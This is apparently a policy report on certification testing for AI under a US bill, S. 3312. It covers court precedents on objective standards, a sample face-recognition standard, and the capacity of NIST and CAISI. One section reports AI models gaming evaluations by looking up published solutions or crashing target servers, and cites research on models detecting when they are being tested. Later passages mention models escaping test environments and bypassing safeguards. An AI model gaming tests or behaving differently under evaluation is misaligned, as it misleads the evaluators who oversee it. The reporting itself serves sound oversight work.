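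## What must a testing standard contain?

A certificate is useful only if the company that signs it and the official who checks it would agree on whether the system passed. S. 3312 leaves the content of the tests to the Commerce Department, but each standard must concern testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) and be "practicable" and "stated in objective terms". Courts interpreted the two quoted terms in the 1970s, in disputes over crash-test dummies and truck brakes. Their rulings suggest that Commerce could write a sound standard for some AI systems now but would struggle with others.

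### The four parts of TEVV

Suppose a contractor runs face recognition for a police department at a railroad station. The software compares every passerby with a watchlist of 1,000 people who have outstanding warrants and alerts officers when it finds a likely match. About 40,000 people pass the cameras each day.

- Testing means running the system on inputs with known answers. The contractor searches the watchlist for 100,000 people who are not on it and gets 12 false alerts.
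- Evaluation means judging what the results imply. At that rate the station would have about five false alerts a day, and someone must decide whether officers can check them without detaining innocent people.
- Verification asks whether the system meets its written specification. If the specification allows one false alert in 10,000 searches, 12 in 100,000 is slightly too many.
- Validation asks whether the system suits its actual use. Software that does well on passport photos may do badly at a station, where the cameras look down on people in hats.

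A system can pass verification and still fail validation if its specification was wrong. S. 3312 does not define testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) separately. The table applies the bill's six elements of TEVV to the station.

| Element in S. 3312 | What it could mean at the station |
|---|---|
| Open, testable specifications of realistic performance | Limits on false alerts and missed matches |
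| Methods and metrics for trustworthiness, including robustness | Repeat tests with masks, glare and a dirty lens |
| Quality standards for training and test data | Rules on who appears in the photos, and checks for wrong names |
| Requirements for validation, integration and legal compliance | A trial period before officers act on alerts |
| Tools to monitor behavior, track incidents and detect emergent properties | A log of every alert and its outcome |
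| Processes for redress and response | A way for someone wrongly stopped to have the error corrected |

The first two elements can produce a number to compare with a limit. The others mostly describe things a company should have or do, and an inspector can easily check some of them, such as whether the log exists. Emergent properties, meaning behavior that nobody designed, are much harder to check because a tester can't list them all in advance.

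### Why the NIST framework has no pass mark

The table shows how closely the risk assessment in S. 3312 follows the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

| NIST function | What S. 3312 asks the company to describe | A possible answer from the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies and practices for mapping, measuring and managing AI risk | A manager approves each change to the watchlist |
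| Map | The system's structure, context and capabilities | Where the cameras are and what officers do with alerts |
| Measure | Tools and methods for analyzing and monitoring risk | A monthly count of false alerts |
| Manage | How the company assigns resources to the risks it has found | Two staff members investigate every false alert |

NIST's framework is written for organizations of every kind, so it lets each one set its own risk tolerance, as the bill's assessment does. That works for voluntary advice, but it gives an inspector no limit to enforce. An inspector could fault a contractor for having no policy or for ignoring the one it has, but not for deciding to tolerate 50 false alerts a day.

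The framework can still improve safety, because it makes a company look for risks that no standard test covers. But certification requires more definite criteria than the framework provides, and the bill's requirement for "objective terms" is a step toward them.

### The crash-test dummy that failed in court

In 1971 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency, ordered carmakers to install restraints that work without any action by the occupants, which in practice meant airbags. A car would comply if the forces on a dummy stayed below set limits in crashes such as a 30-mph impact with a barrier. Chrysler, Ford and other carmakers challenged the rule in a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, which struck down the specification for the dummy in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972).

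The specification allowed the dummy's neck to be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, and the neck's stiffness affected the forces on the head. It also gave laboratories too much freedom in building the head and chest. Two laboratories could therefore each build a dummy that met the specification, crash identical cars and get different results. The engineering committee responsible for the document had already concluded that it could serve only as a guide.

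The court held that an objective test must be "capable of producing identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated". A rational procedure must also give a decisive result, based on instrument readings instead of human opinion. The judges explained that a carmaker certifies its own vehicles and faces large penalties if it is wrong, so it needs to know that a government test will confirm its own. A company that certified an AI system under S. 3312 would be in the same position.

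NHTSA promised to publish a better specification later and said it would not penalize a carmaker if the difference in results came from the dummies. The court rejected both defenses, partly because the second would have required officials to judge why two tests disagreed. Commerce probably couldn't make up for a vague AI standard by promising to apply it reasonably.

The Sixth Circuit rejected the carmakers' claim that a "practicable" standard could demand only existing technology. It ruled that NHTSA could require them to develop new technology, as long as the agency did not demand the impossible or put them out of business. However, NHTSA could not require them to invent the test device as well. On this reasoning, Commerce could require a lower error rate than any AI product has yet achieved, but it would need a working test first.

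Judge William Miller, who dissented in part, thought "objective" should mean "measurable", and that the agency could set the limit first and develop the test later with the industry's help. He also pointed out that the majority's definition might exclude a sensible visual check, such as whether a dummy stays inside a car as it rolls over. His reading would suit AI regulators because they could set limits while the science of testing is still developing. But another appeals court adopted the majority's definition six years later.

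### Why an objective test can still be impracticable

The second case, *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), concerned truck brakes. NHTSA required trucks to stop within a fixed distance on a road with a specified "skid number", a measure of friction. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the test was objective, because the same truck on a surface with the same friction would give the same result, but found it impracticable. A real road's friction changes over time and with use, so a manufacturer could not reliably reproduce the official conditions and would have to build brakes that exceeded the stated requirement.

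NHTSA replied that it allowed for this by testing on a stickier surface than the rule specified. The court wanted the allowance in the rule itself. It also found that the skid number assumed a tire that nobody made anymore. An AI standard could have the same defect if it relied on a commercial model to grade answers and the developer then withdrew that model.

The case also matters for small deployers. Many companies that turned a bare truck chassis into a dump truck or cement mixer could not afford to road-test every vehicle, yet the rule specified no other way to show due care. The Ninth Circuit told NHTSA to provide one. While the case was pending, the agency also began requiring chassis makers to certify that a truck would comply if the next company followed their instructions. Commerce could copy both ideas. The face recognition developer would certify its algorithm for stated conditions,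 and the station contractor would then have to test only its own cameras and settings.

Neither ruling would bind a court interpreting S. 3312, because both concern another statute. But the sponsors copied that statute's wording, so judges would probably start with these cases. The bill also requires the Secretary to consider "transparent, replicable, and objective assessments" when writing a standard, which fits the same interpretation.

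### What an AI test would need

A testing standard must first specify the inputs. If it called for "a diverse set of photographs", two laboratories could choose very different ones, which would repeat the mistake with the dummy's neck. Commerce would have to specify either a numbered collection, with the correct answer for each item, or a precise method of drawing a new collection.

The procedure must also be complete. For the station, it would specify the software version, the alert threshold, the size of the watchlist and how to treat blurred images. For a chatbot, it would specify the instructions given to the model, the tools available to it, the number of attempts and the scoring method. If people score the answers, a company could object that the result depends on opinion. If another AI model scores them, that model is part of the measuring equipment, as the dummy was, and its version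 has to stay fixed.

Some systems give more repeatable test results than others. A face recognition algorithm normally gives the same score each time it compares the same two images. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Commerce could define the result as an error rate over many runs, with a stated margin for chance. A company might argue that this is not an "identical" result, but Commerce could reply that the rule for passing is exact even though individual answers vary.

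If Commerce publishes a fixed set of test photos or questions, developers can train on it, but if Commerce keeps the set hidden, a company can't confirm its result before it certifies. A reasonable compromise is to publish the procedure and a practice set drawn from the same population, and keep the official set hidden.

### A sample standard for face identification

NIST already runs hidden tests of this kind for face recognition. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on photos the developers never see. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes these benchmarks as independent, repeatable and statistically robust, but notes that they are not certification. They rank algorithms but do not set a passing score.

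The sample below adds a pass mark, with illustrative limits. A false alert occurs when the system returns a match for someone who is not on the watchlist, and a miss occurs when it fails to find someone who is.

| Provision | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Scope | Automated alerts from a watchlist of up to 1,000 adults |
| Population | 16 groups, formed from two sexes, four regions of ancestry and two age bands (18–64, and 65 or over) |
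| False alerts | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 searches in every group |
| Misses | Fewer than 5 percent of searches in every group |
| Image conditions | At least 60 pixels between the eyes and the head turned no more than 30 degrees; the system must reject other images |
| Pass mark | Both limits met in all 16 groups at one threshold, with 95 percent confidence for each limit |
| Retest | After any change to the software, threshold or cameras, and at least every two years, with new hidden photos |

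The separate limits for each group matter because an average can hide large differences. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one algorithm, using a single fixed threshold, wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 but about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

Each extra name on the watchlist adds another chance of a false match, as with the shop's list of suspected shoplifters. If the false match rate for one comparison is *f* and the list contains *n* people from the same group, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* (NIST, 2022). With ten Nigerian women over 65 on the list, another woman from that group would have a 13 percent chance of causing a false alert. With ten young Polish men on the list, the chance for another young Polish man would be about 0.06 percent. An operator would use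 a stricter threshold for a watchlist, and the formula does not fit some search algorithms, so Commerce should test the whole search directly.

Assigning people to groups is difficult. NIST's records don't include ethnicity, so it uses country of birth instead. Country of birth would not indicate the ethnicity of most Americans, so the sample standard would have to rely on volunteers' self-reported ancestry. Using more groups reveals more problems but also costs more. The tables in NIST's *FRTE Demographics* divide people into 50 groups, using five regions, five age bands and two sexes.

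The sample requires a single threshold because a camera system usually can't adjust the threshold for each person. NIST recommends choosing the threshold that controls false alerts in the worst-affected group, but this makes the system miss more wanted people in every group.

Image conditions affect misses and false matches differently. Critics say NIST's photos are too good to represent real deployments. NIST accepts that it does not have every kind of bad photo, but replies that large group differences in false matches appear even in good ones. Misses rise when the light is poor or the camera is at the wrong height. Very poor images can also cause false matches, and Grother shows a face only 32 pixels by 24 that gets a high score against the wrong person. The sample therefore requires the system to reject images outside its limits.

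Recent results suggest that the limits are within reach, at least on good photos. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that in July 2024 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 percent of people at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The sample allows only a tenth as many false alerts but about 33 times as many misses. In August 2026 the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its latest algorithm made over 40 percent fewer errors in NIST's visa and border test than its 2025 submission.

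Such progress also explains the retest rule. NIST warns that the meaning of a threshold often changes between versions of the same product, so a contractor that installed a better algorithm and kept the old threshold could get more false alerts. But never updating can mean missing matches that newer algorithms would find. Grother shows two photos of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, that two algorithms from 2014 failed to match and two newer ones matched easily.

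### How many searches would prove it?

If the true rate of false alerts is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent searches is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below some limit, a tester needs to run enough searches that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of producing no false alerts. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 searches with no false alerts.

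The test needs 30,000 error-free searches for each group, or 480,000 for all 16. Each search should involve a different person, because ten photos of one person do not count as ten independent trials. A system that produces some false alerts can still pass if the test is larger.

| False alerts in a group | Searches needed in that group | Total for 16 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 480,000 |
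| 1 | 47,000 | 760,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 1.0 million |
| 5 | 105,000 | 1.7 million |

The smallest test is likely to fail even a good product. Suppose an algorithm's actual false-alert rate is 1 in 100,000 in every group, one-tenth of the standard's limit. It has a 74 percent chance of producing no false alerts in 30,000 searches for one group, but less than a 1 percent chance of doing so for all 16 groups. If the standard instead required 105,000 searches per group and allowed up to five false alerts in each, the same algorithm would pass in all 16 groups about 99 percent of the time. Commerce would have to fix the number of searches in advance so that a company could not keep testing until its results looked good.

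Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. An algorithm exactly at the limit in one group has a 5 percent chance of passing that part of the test by luck. Over 14 attempts, its chance of passing at least once is just over 50 percent. The standard should therefore limit the number of attempts or require evidence of a real change to the algorithm between them.

NIST has worked at this scale before. Its test of group differences in database searches uses 858,098 search photos of 654,431 people. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) processed 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people with 189 algorithms. These images came from government records, though, and nobody has 1.7 million labeled images from station cameras. A practical test could measure false alerts mainly on existing government photos, with a smaller check on station images, and measure misses with volunteers at the station.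 With 1,000 volunteers in each group, a system could miss up to 38 in a group and the test would still show a miss rate below 5 percent.

### Where the method strains

Now suppose an electric utility gives its control-room operators an assistant built on a general-purpose language model, and Commerce wants it to give dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers. A tester could ask 30,000 questions and get no dangerous answer, but that result would apply only to questions drawn from the same source. A tester can sample the people at the station, but the assistant's population is everything an operator might type, including questions about a storm unlike any before it. An attacker would also search for the rare question that produces a bad answer instead of choosing questions at random.

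NIST statisticians addressed part of this problem in a February 2026 report on evaluating language models. They distinguished a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark, or standard test set, from its accuracy on the wider class of questions the benchmark represents. The second figure is more uncertain, but it is usually the one a regulator needs. The statistical methods for estimating it help only if someone has defined the wider class.

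Small changes in a prompt's format can also alter the result. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only features such as spacing and punctuation, keeping the meaning the same. The accuracy of one open model, LLaMA-2-13B, changed by as much as 76 percentage points on a single task. Newer models may be steadier, but the finding shows why a standard can't leave the format to the tester. Fixing one format makes the test repeatable, but operators won't all use that format. A better test would draw from many specified formats and report the worst result as well as the average.

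Tools make the conditions still harder to control. In late 2025 CAISI described how models had cheated on its coding and cybersecurity tests. Some searched the internet for published solutions to a hacking exercise. Others crashed the target server instead of exploiting the weakness the exercise was about. An automatic scorer could count such attempts as successes and overstate the skill being tested. Removing internet access prevents some of this cheating, but the test may then understate what the model can do for a customer who allows internet access.

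Leaked questions have a similar effect. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI, wrote roughly 1,200 new problems in school mathematics that matched the style and difficulty of a popular public benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old ones. The most advanced models showed little sign of this. Keeping the questions secret reduces this risk, but a developer may still see them if the test runs through its own service, so Commerce would need to replace them regularly.

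A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank them correctly about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. The study did not measure whether models changed their behavior when they recognized a test, but it weakens the assumption behind every product test that the product behaves the same way in the laboratory and in use.

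Many benchmarks have more basic faults. For a 2025 study, Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 16 percent of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Many benchmarks also set out to measure broad qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a clear, agreed definition. They can still be useful for comparing models, which is why most researchers write them, but Commerce could not copy a popular benchmark into a rule and expect the rule to survive a lawsuit.

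CAISI has begun to give more practical advice. Its January 2026 draft guide to automated benchmarks covers choosing a test that fits the question, recording how testers ran it and reporting the uncertainty in the results. If evaluators followed it, Commerce could repeat their tests much more easily. But the guide is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

Some tests are also easier than others to repeat after an update. An automated test can run again overnight, but a test that needs experts to read thousands of answers takes longer, and developers may change the model before the experts finish.

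### Standards for results and standards for processes

A performance standard sets a limit on a result, such as at most one false alert in 10,000 searches, and lets the company decide how to meet it. A process standard requires specific steps, such as keeping a log or having a second person check each alert. S. 3312 directs the advisory committee to ensure that standards are "performance-based", but much of the bill's definition of TEVV concerns processes.

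Performance standards leave more room for invention, and they don't reward a company for paperwork alone. But a product can pass the test and still fail in use. The truck-brake rule led manufacturers to install early antilock systems, and spot checks by a freight company and by General Motors found that 48 to 65 percent of them were not working properly. The Ninth Circuit criticized NHTSA for doing no compliance tests in the rule's first year and suspended the required stopping distance from 60 mph until the agency had better evidence.

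Face recognition has comparable problems outside the laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving a mistaken match in the United States through March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed the suspect was not pregnant. A more accurate algorithm would make such errors rarer, but an officer could have prevented this one by comparing the video with Woodruff. Even if the station's software met the sample standard, it could produce up to four false alerts a day among 40,000 passersby.

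The station therefore needs both kinds of rule. A process rule can also be objective if Commerce writes it narrowly enough. Instead of telling the station to "maintain appropriate human oversight," which is open to dispute, Commerce could require that a trained officer compare the two images and record the decision before anyone approaches the person, which an inspector can check. No one can yet state a convincing error rate for the utility's assistant, so Commerce would have to rely more on process rules there. It could require the utility to log the assistant's advice, report dangerous answers and keep the assistant from operating switches directly.

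### Is it too early to write standards?

Opponents of early standards can point to all these weaknesses in AI testing. A poor standard may be worse than none if companies train their models to pass it and customers trust the certificate. It could also fail in court and delay the whole program. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill for voluntary standards, would have CAISI catalog existing AI metrics and test whether they work, which suggests that its sponsors are unsure about the available tests.

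One argument is that AI systems differ too much for a single testing standard. Face identification has agreed definitions of error, large test data sets hidden from developers, and years of government testing. A grid controller also has a fixed job, and engineers can replay past storms and sensor failures in a simulator and count how often the controller breaks operating limits. Commerce could write rules for these systems first and require developers of general models to publish test results without having to meet a pass mark. The three-year plan in S. 3312 could set out that order.

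Setting standards first for the risks that are easiest to measure could leave more serious ones unaddressed. A certificate for face recognition does not reduce the risk from a model that can help attack a power grid. Officials might also keep refining the easy standards instead of starting on the hard ones. Congress could reduce that danger by giving Commerce a deadline to propose a test for each serious risk or explain publicly why it could not.

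The dummy's later history gives some support to the argument for beginning early. Rhule, in a conference paper on NHTSA's website, recounts that the agency developed new specifications after the *Chrysler* decision and put them into federal regulations in 1973, a year after it lost the case. Because the rule was pending, NHTSA had a specific measurement to fix and a reason to do it quickly. A language model is far harder to specify than a dummy's neck, so Commerce should not expect to solve its testing problems in a year. It could still publish draft tests before it sets any pass marks, let companies and outside laboratories run them on the same systems, and make binding only the tests that give consistent results.

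## Can Commerce and NIST do the job?

Under S. 3312, NIST would have done much of the technical work on AI standards, and the Secretary of Commerce would have enforced them. NIST has a long record in measurement, but it does not regulate industries and its AI center is small. The White House has also given other departments the leading role in AI security, so a law like S. 3312 would have to bring that work back to Commerce.

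### What NIST may do by law

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards to maintain the country's units of measurement. The agency does research, calibrates instruments and helps industry write standards. No statute gives it a general power to order companies to follow those standards, so it describes itself as non-regulatory. Congress kept to this model when it directed NIST to write a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

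NIST has one strong investigative power. After the World Trade Center collapsed, Congress let it subpoena records and witnesses when it investigates a deadly building failure. These investigations are meant to find out why the building failed, not to punish anyone, and the law keeps NIST's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

Other authorities often make NIST's standards binding. For example, NIST publishes the handbook that limits the error of a gas pump already in service to 6 cubic inches in five gallons, about half a percent. States write the handbook's limits into their own law and handle the inspections and penalties. Their inspectors can shut down a pump that fails.

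### The preference for private standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where they can. In these bodies, manufacturers, customers and other experts negotiate standards. An agency may write its own standard if the private one would conflict with the law or be impractical, but it must explain the choice to the White House budget office. The Consumer Product Safety Commission followed this policy when it based the federal crib rule on a standard from ASTM International, a private body.

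The best-known candidate for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organizations should manage their AI systems. It requires processes such as risk assessments and internal audits, but it doesn't set error limits for products. Commerce could reasonably find it inadequate for testing a grid controller and write its own standard.

The policy would therefore not prevent Commerce from setting pass marks, though it could slow the department down and give opponents another argument against a rule. Private committees have expertise, and using their work saves public money. But the companies with the most staff to send to meetings would help write the test they later have to pass. Congress could settle the matter by stating in an AI law that Commerce may depart from private standards whenever safety requires it.

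### Would enforcement cost NIST its data?

The main objection to giving NIST a role in enforcement is that companies would stop confiding in it. A developer that finds a weakness in its model can now ask NIST's experts for help without fearing a fine. If the same experts could punish the developer, its lawyers would want to review every email before it was sent. As a result, NIST would learn less about how AI systems fail, and its standards would get worse.

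Experience in aviation lends some support to this concern. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. It soon concluded that pilots would be more candid with a neutral agency, and in 1976 it had NASA take over the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally does not use them to punish pilots.

The same example suggests letting one body measure and another enforce. Commerce has split the work this way before, under the Fastener Quality Act, which Congress passed in 1990 after an investigation found substandard bolts in military equipment. NIST wrote the technical rules and accredited testing laboratories, while the bureau that enforces export controls handled violations. A different problem arose when too few laboratories were accredited in time. Commerce therefore repeatedly postponed the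 testing requirement, and in 1999 Congress cut the law back.

NIST and the export bureau both answer to the Secretary of Commerce, unlike NASA and the aviation regulator, which are separate agencies. A company might therefore doubt that a promise of confidentiality would hold after a scandal, so Congress would have to put the protection in the statute.

The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a House bill from the California Democrat Ted Lieu, goes too far in protecting information that companies share with NIST's AI center. It would prohibit any federal, state, local or tribal agency from using that information to regulate the company that shared it. Suppose a utility gave the center test results showing that its grid controller fails in freezing weather. On a literal reading, Commerce could not use those results even if the utility had already certified the controller as safe. A narrower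 clause would protect information a company volunteers when seeking help, but not the evidence behind a certificate.

### Encryption products: a NIST test with legal force

NIST already runs one certification program that a market depends on. It covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data inside a product such as a laptop or a router. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive unclassified information must use modules that meet the FIPS 140 standard. NIST develops the standard, and the Secretary of Commerce has legal authority to make it compulsory for agencies.

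NIST and the Canadian government have run the validation program together since 1995. It works in four steps:

1. The vendor hires a private laboratory that NIST has accredited.
2. The laboratory inspects the design and runs tests, for example by giving the module inputs for which the correct encrypted output is known.
3. Government reviewers examine the laboratory's report and send back questions.
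4. If the answers satisfy them, they issue a certificate, normally for five years.

The program restricts only federal buyers, so a vendor may sell an unvalidated module to anyone else, but it loses most of the federal market. NIST has refused and withdrawn certificates for decades while working closely with the same vendors, which suggests that companies can tolerate NIST judging their products. This record is weaker evidence that they would tolerate fines, because vendors apply by choice and the worst NIST can do is refuse or withdraw a certificate.

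The queue is the program's best-known weakness. In 2024 and 2025, vendors commonly waited more than a year for a certificate after their laboratory had finished its work. NIST responded by issuing interim certificates, which require a lighter review and last two years. It had also scheduled the last certificates under the previous version of the standard to expire in September 2026, so many vendors had reason to apply for new ones at about the same time.

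Queues like this grow quickly even when reviewers fall only slightly behind. If reviewers can finish 40 files a month and laboratories send 50, the backlog grows by 120 files a year. After two years, a new file would have 240 others ahead of it and would wait six months for review to begin. An AI developer that releases a model every three months would have released two newer ones by then.

Updates make the problem worse. When a vendor fixes a security flaw in an encryption module, the fixed version may need another review while the flawed one is still certified. An agency then has to choose between the certified version and the safer one. AI systems change more often than encryption modules do, and the tests for them are less settled.

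S. 3312 would avoid this queue because it relies on self-certification, but the department would need investigators to find false certificates later. The validation program shows that NIST can run a binding test for a narrow technical product, but it is weaker evidence that NIST could review hundreds of AI systems before anyone may use them.

### How the AI center changed

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST. According to *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki entry by EA Crux Project, the institute's first budget was $10 million, and its consortium had more than 280 member organizations by December 2024. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. Working with its British counterpart, the institute then tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet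 and OpenAI's o1, and published both sets of results.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. The new mission put more weight on security threats and foreign competition. Commerce also told the center to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to work with other parts of the department, including the export-control bureau.

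The center's published evaluations since then have concentrated on Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. The latest assessment listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. These evaluations show that the center can test advanced models, but criticizing a foreign competitor's model is politically easier than criticizing an American one.

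The center still has access to American models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine new models before public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). These agreements are voluntary, so a developer that disliked the results could withdraw.

The name changed again after President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). NIST now calls the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, although most bills still use CAISI. The unit has had three names in three years, but the change in its mission matters more. Lutnick made that change without a vote in Congress,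 and a later secretary could do the same.

Technical work has continued under the new name. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon. It has also published practices for responding to incidents during training and testing, and organized a consortium with six task groups on AI measurement. All of this would help Commerce write a binding standard, but none of it obliges companies to do anything.

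### Is the center large enough?

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call. If an expert costs $300,000 a year in salary, benefits and office expenses, the full amount would pay for 33 experts and leave almost nothing for computing. If half the money went to computing, the rest would pay for 16. The whole budget is about 7 percent of the $139 million cost of the chips in the earlier example of a single training run with 10^26 operations.

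Testing costs far less than training, and companies can give the center access to their models, so a small team can evaluate a few frontier models a year. The same team could not also write standards for power grids and face recognition, answer companies' questions, and help investigate suspicious certificates.

In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, urged the administration to ensure that the center had enough money and technical expertise to keep pace with frontier models. Their letter, excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, refers to tens of thousands of incidents in which models escaped test environments, bypassed safeguards or took other unexpected actions. Companies and researchers were still examining those incidents, so the number does not show how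 many were serious.

Pay is another obstacle, because a skilled AI tester can earn several times a government salary at a frontier developer. Congress has let NIST hire a limited number of "critical technical experts" under special rules, and several current bills would extend or expand that authority. Faster hiring helps, but companies may still recruit the people the government trains.

### The bills to make CAISI permanent

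The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026 (S. 3952) would give the center a statutory basis. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in February with Cantwell, Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Under the Senate text, the center would help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems, using public information or information that companies choose to provide.

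The bill lists 17 functions for the center, including building defenses against data poisoning (in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from), examining how AI could help the government combat fraud, and keeping a list of occupations that need more training. Many of these tasks are useful, but they could take a small staff away from the tests a certification law would need.

The House Science Committee unanimously approved Jay Obernolte's bill in June 2026. It would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reports. Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the cap on technical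 experts.

The committee's bill appears to leave the center without regulatory power too. Obernolte's broader June draft with Trahan relied on voluntary guidelines, as did several other AI bills the committee approved the same day. Lieu's bill would explicitly give NIST no new enforcement authority, require no company to share data, and expire after six years.

S. 3952 and Lieu's bill would make the center harder to abolish and give it a steadier mission, but neither would require any company to pass a test. A later law could build on them by having the Secretary adopt the center's methods as binding standards, much as states do with the gas-pump handbook.

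### The White House arrangement in December 2026

While Congress debated CAISI, the administration built a different system around the security agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, created a voluntary process for frontier models with advanced hacking capabilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and cybersecurity agency, decides which models the process covers. The order tells the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, to design the process. Commerce, acting through NIST's director, is only one of the offices they must consult.

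The tests behind the NSA's decision are classified. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

On 29 September, Trump announced an accord with a group of AI companies that provides for internal and external reviews of their technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as a sign that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports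 that the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force.

A task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees this work. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). If the 120 days began that day, they end on 12 February 2027. The task force has asked the president's science advisers to report on cyber threats to infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control and accountability of models.

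The original accord had no deadlines, but on 3 December the task force met the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and announced dates.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
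| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance with the accord |

The controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The commitments are much weaker than certification under S. 3312. They remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company must also hire its auditor a month before its minimum internal standards are due, so the auditor may at first have little to check the company against. If each company writes its own standards, two auditors could approve very different levels of safety. A common NIST standard would fix this even if the accord stayed voluntary.

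### Does a release now need the government's assent?

No federal rule requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The June order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, and the accord's published deadlines do not include government approval of a release. A developer could skip the 30-day review without breaking any law.

Commerce nevertheless showed in June that it could take a model off the market. It placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find and exploit security flaws. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).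 Commerce lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored the models.

This gives developers a strong practical reason to show officials a model first, because a surprise could lead to another order, but it is not a general approval system. Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety standard because they are designed to keep technology from foreigners and do not set a test that models must pass. They would not help with a faulty grid controller that an American utility built and runs in the United States.

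The episode also qualifies the view that Commerce is too weak to enforce AI rules, since its export bureau affected a major product soon after its release. But the department has no published safety standard that would let a company know in advance how to avoid such an order.

### Rival homes for the power

Congress could give the job to a different department. The table compares the main candidates with Commerce.

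| Home | Expertise | Secrecy | Independence | Enforcement experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
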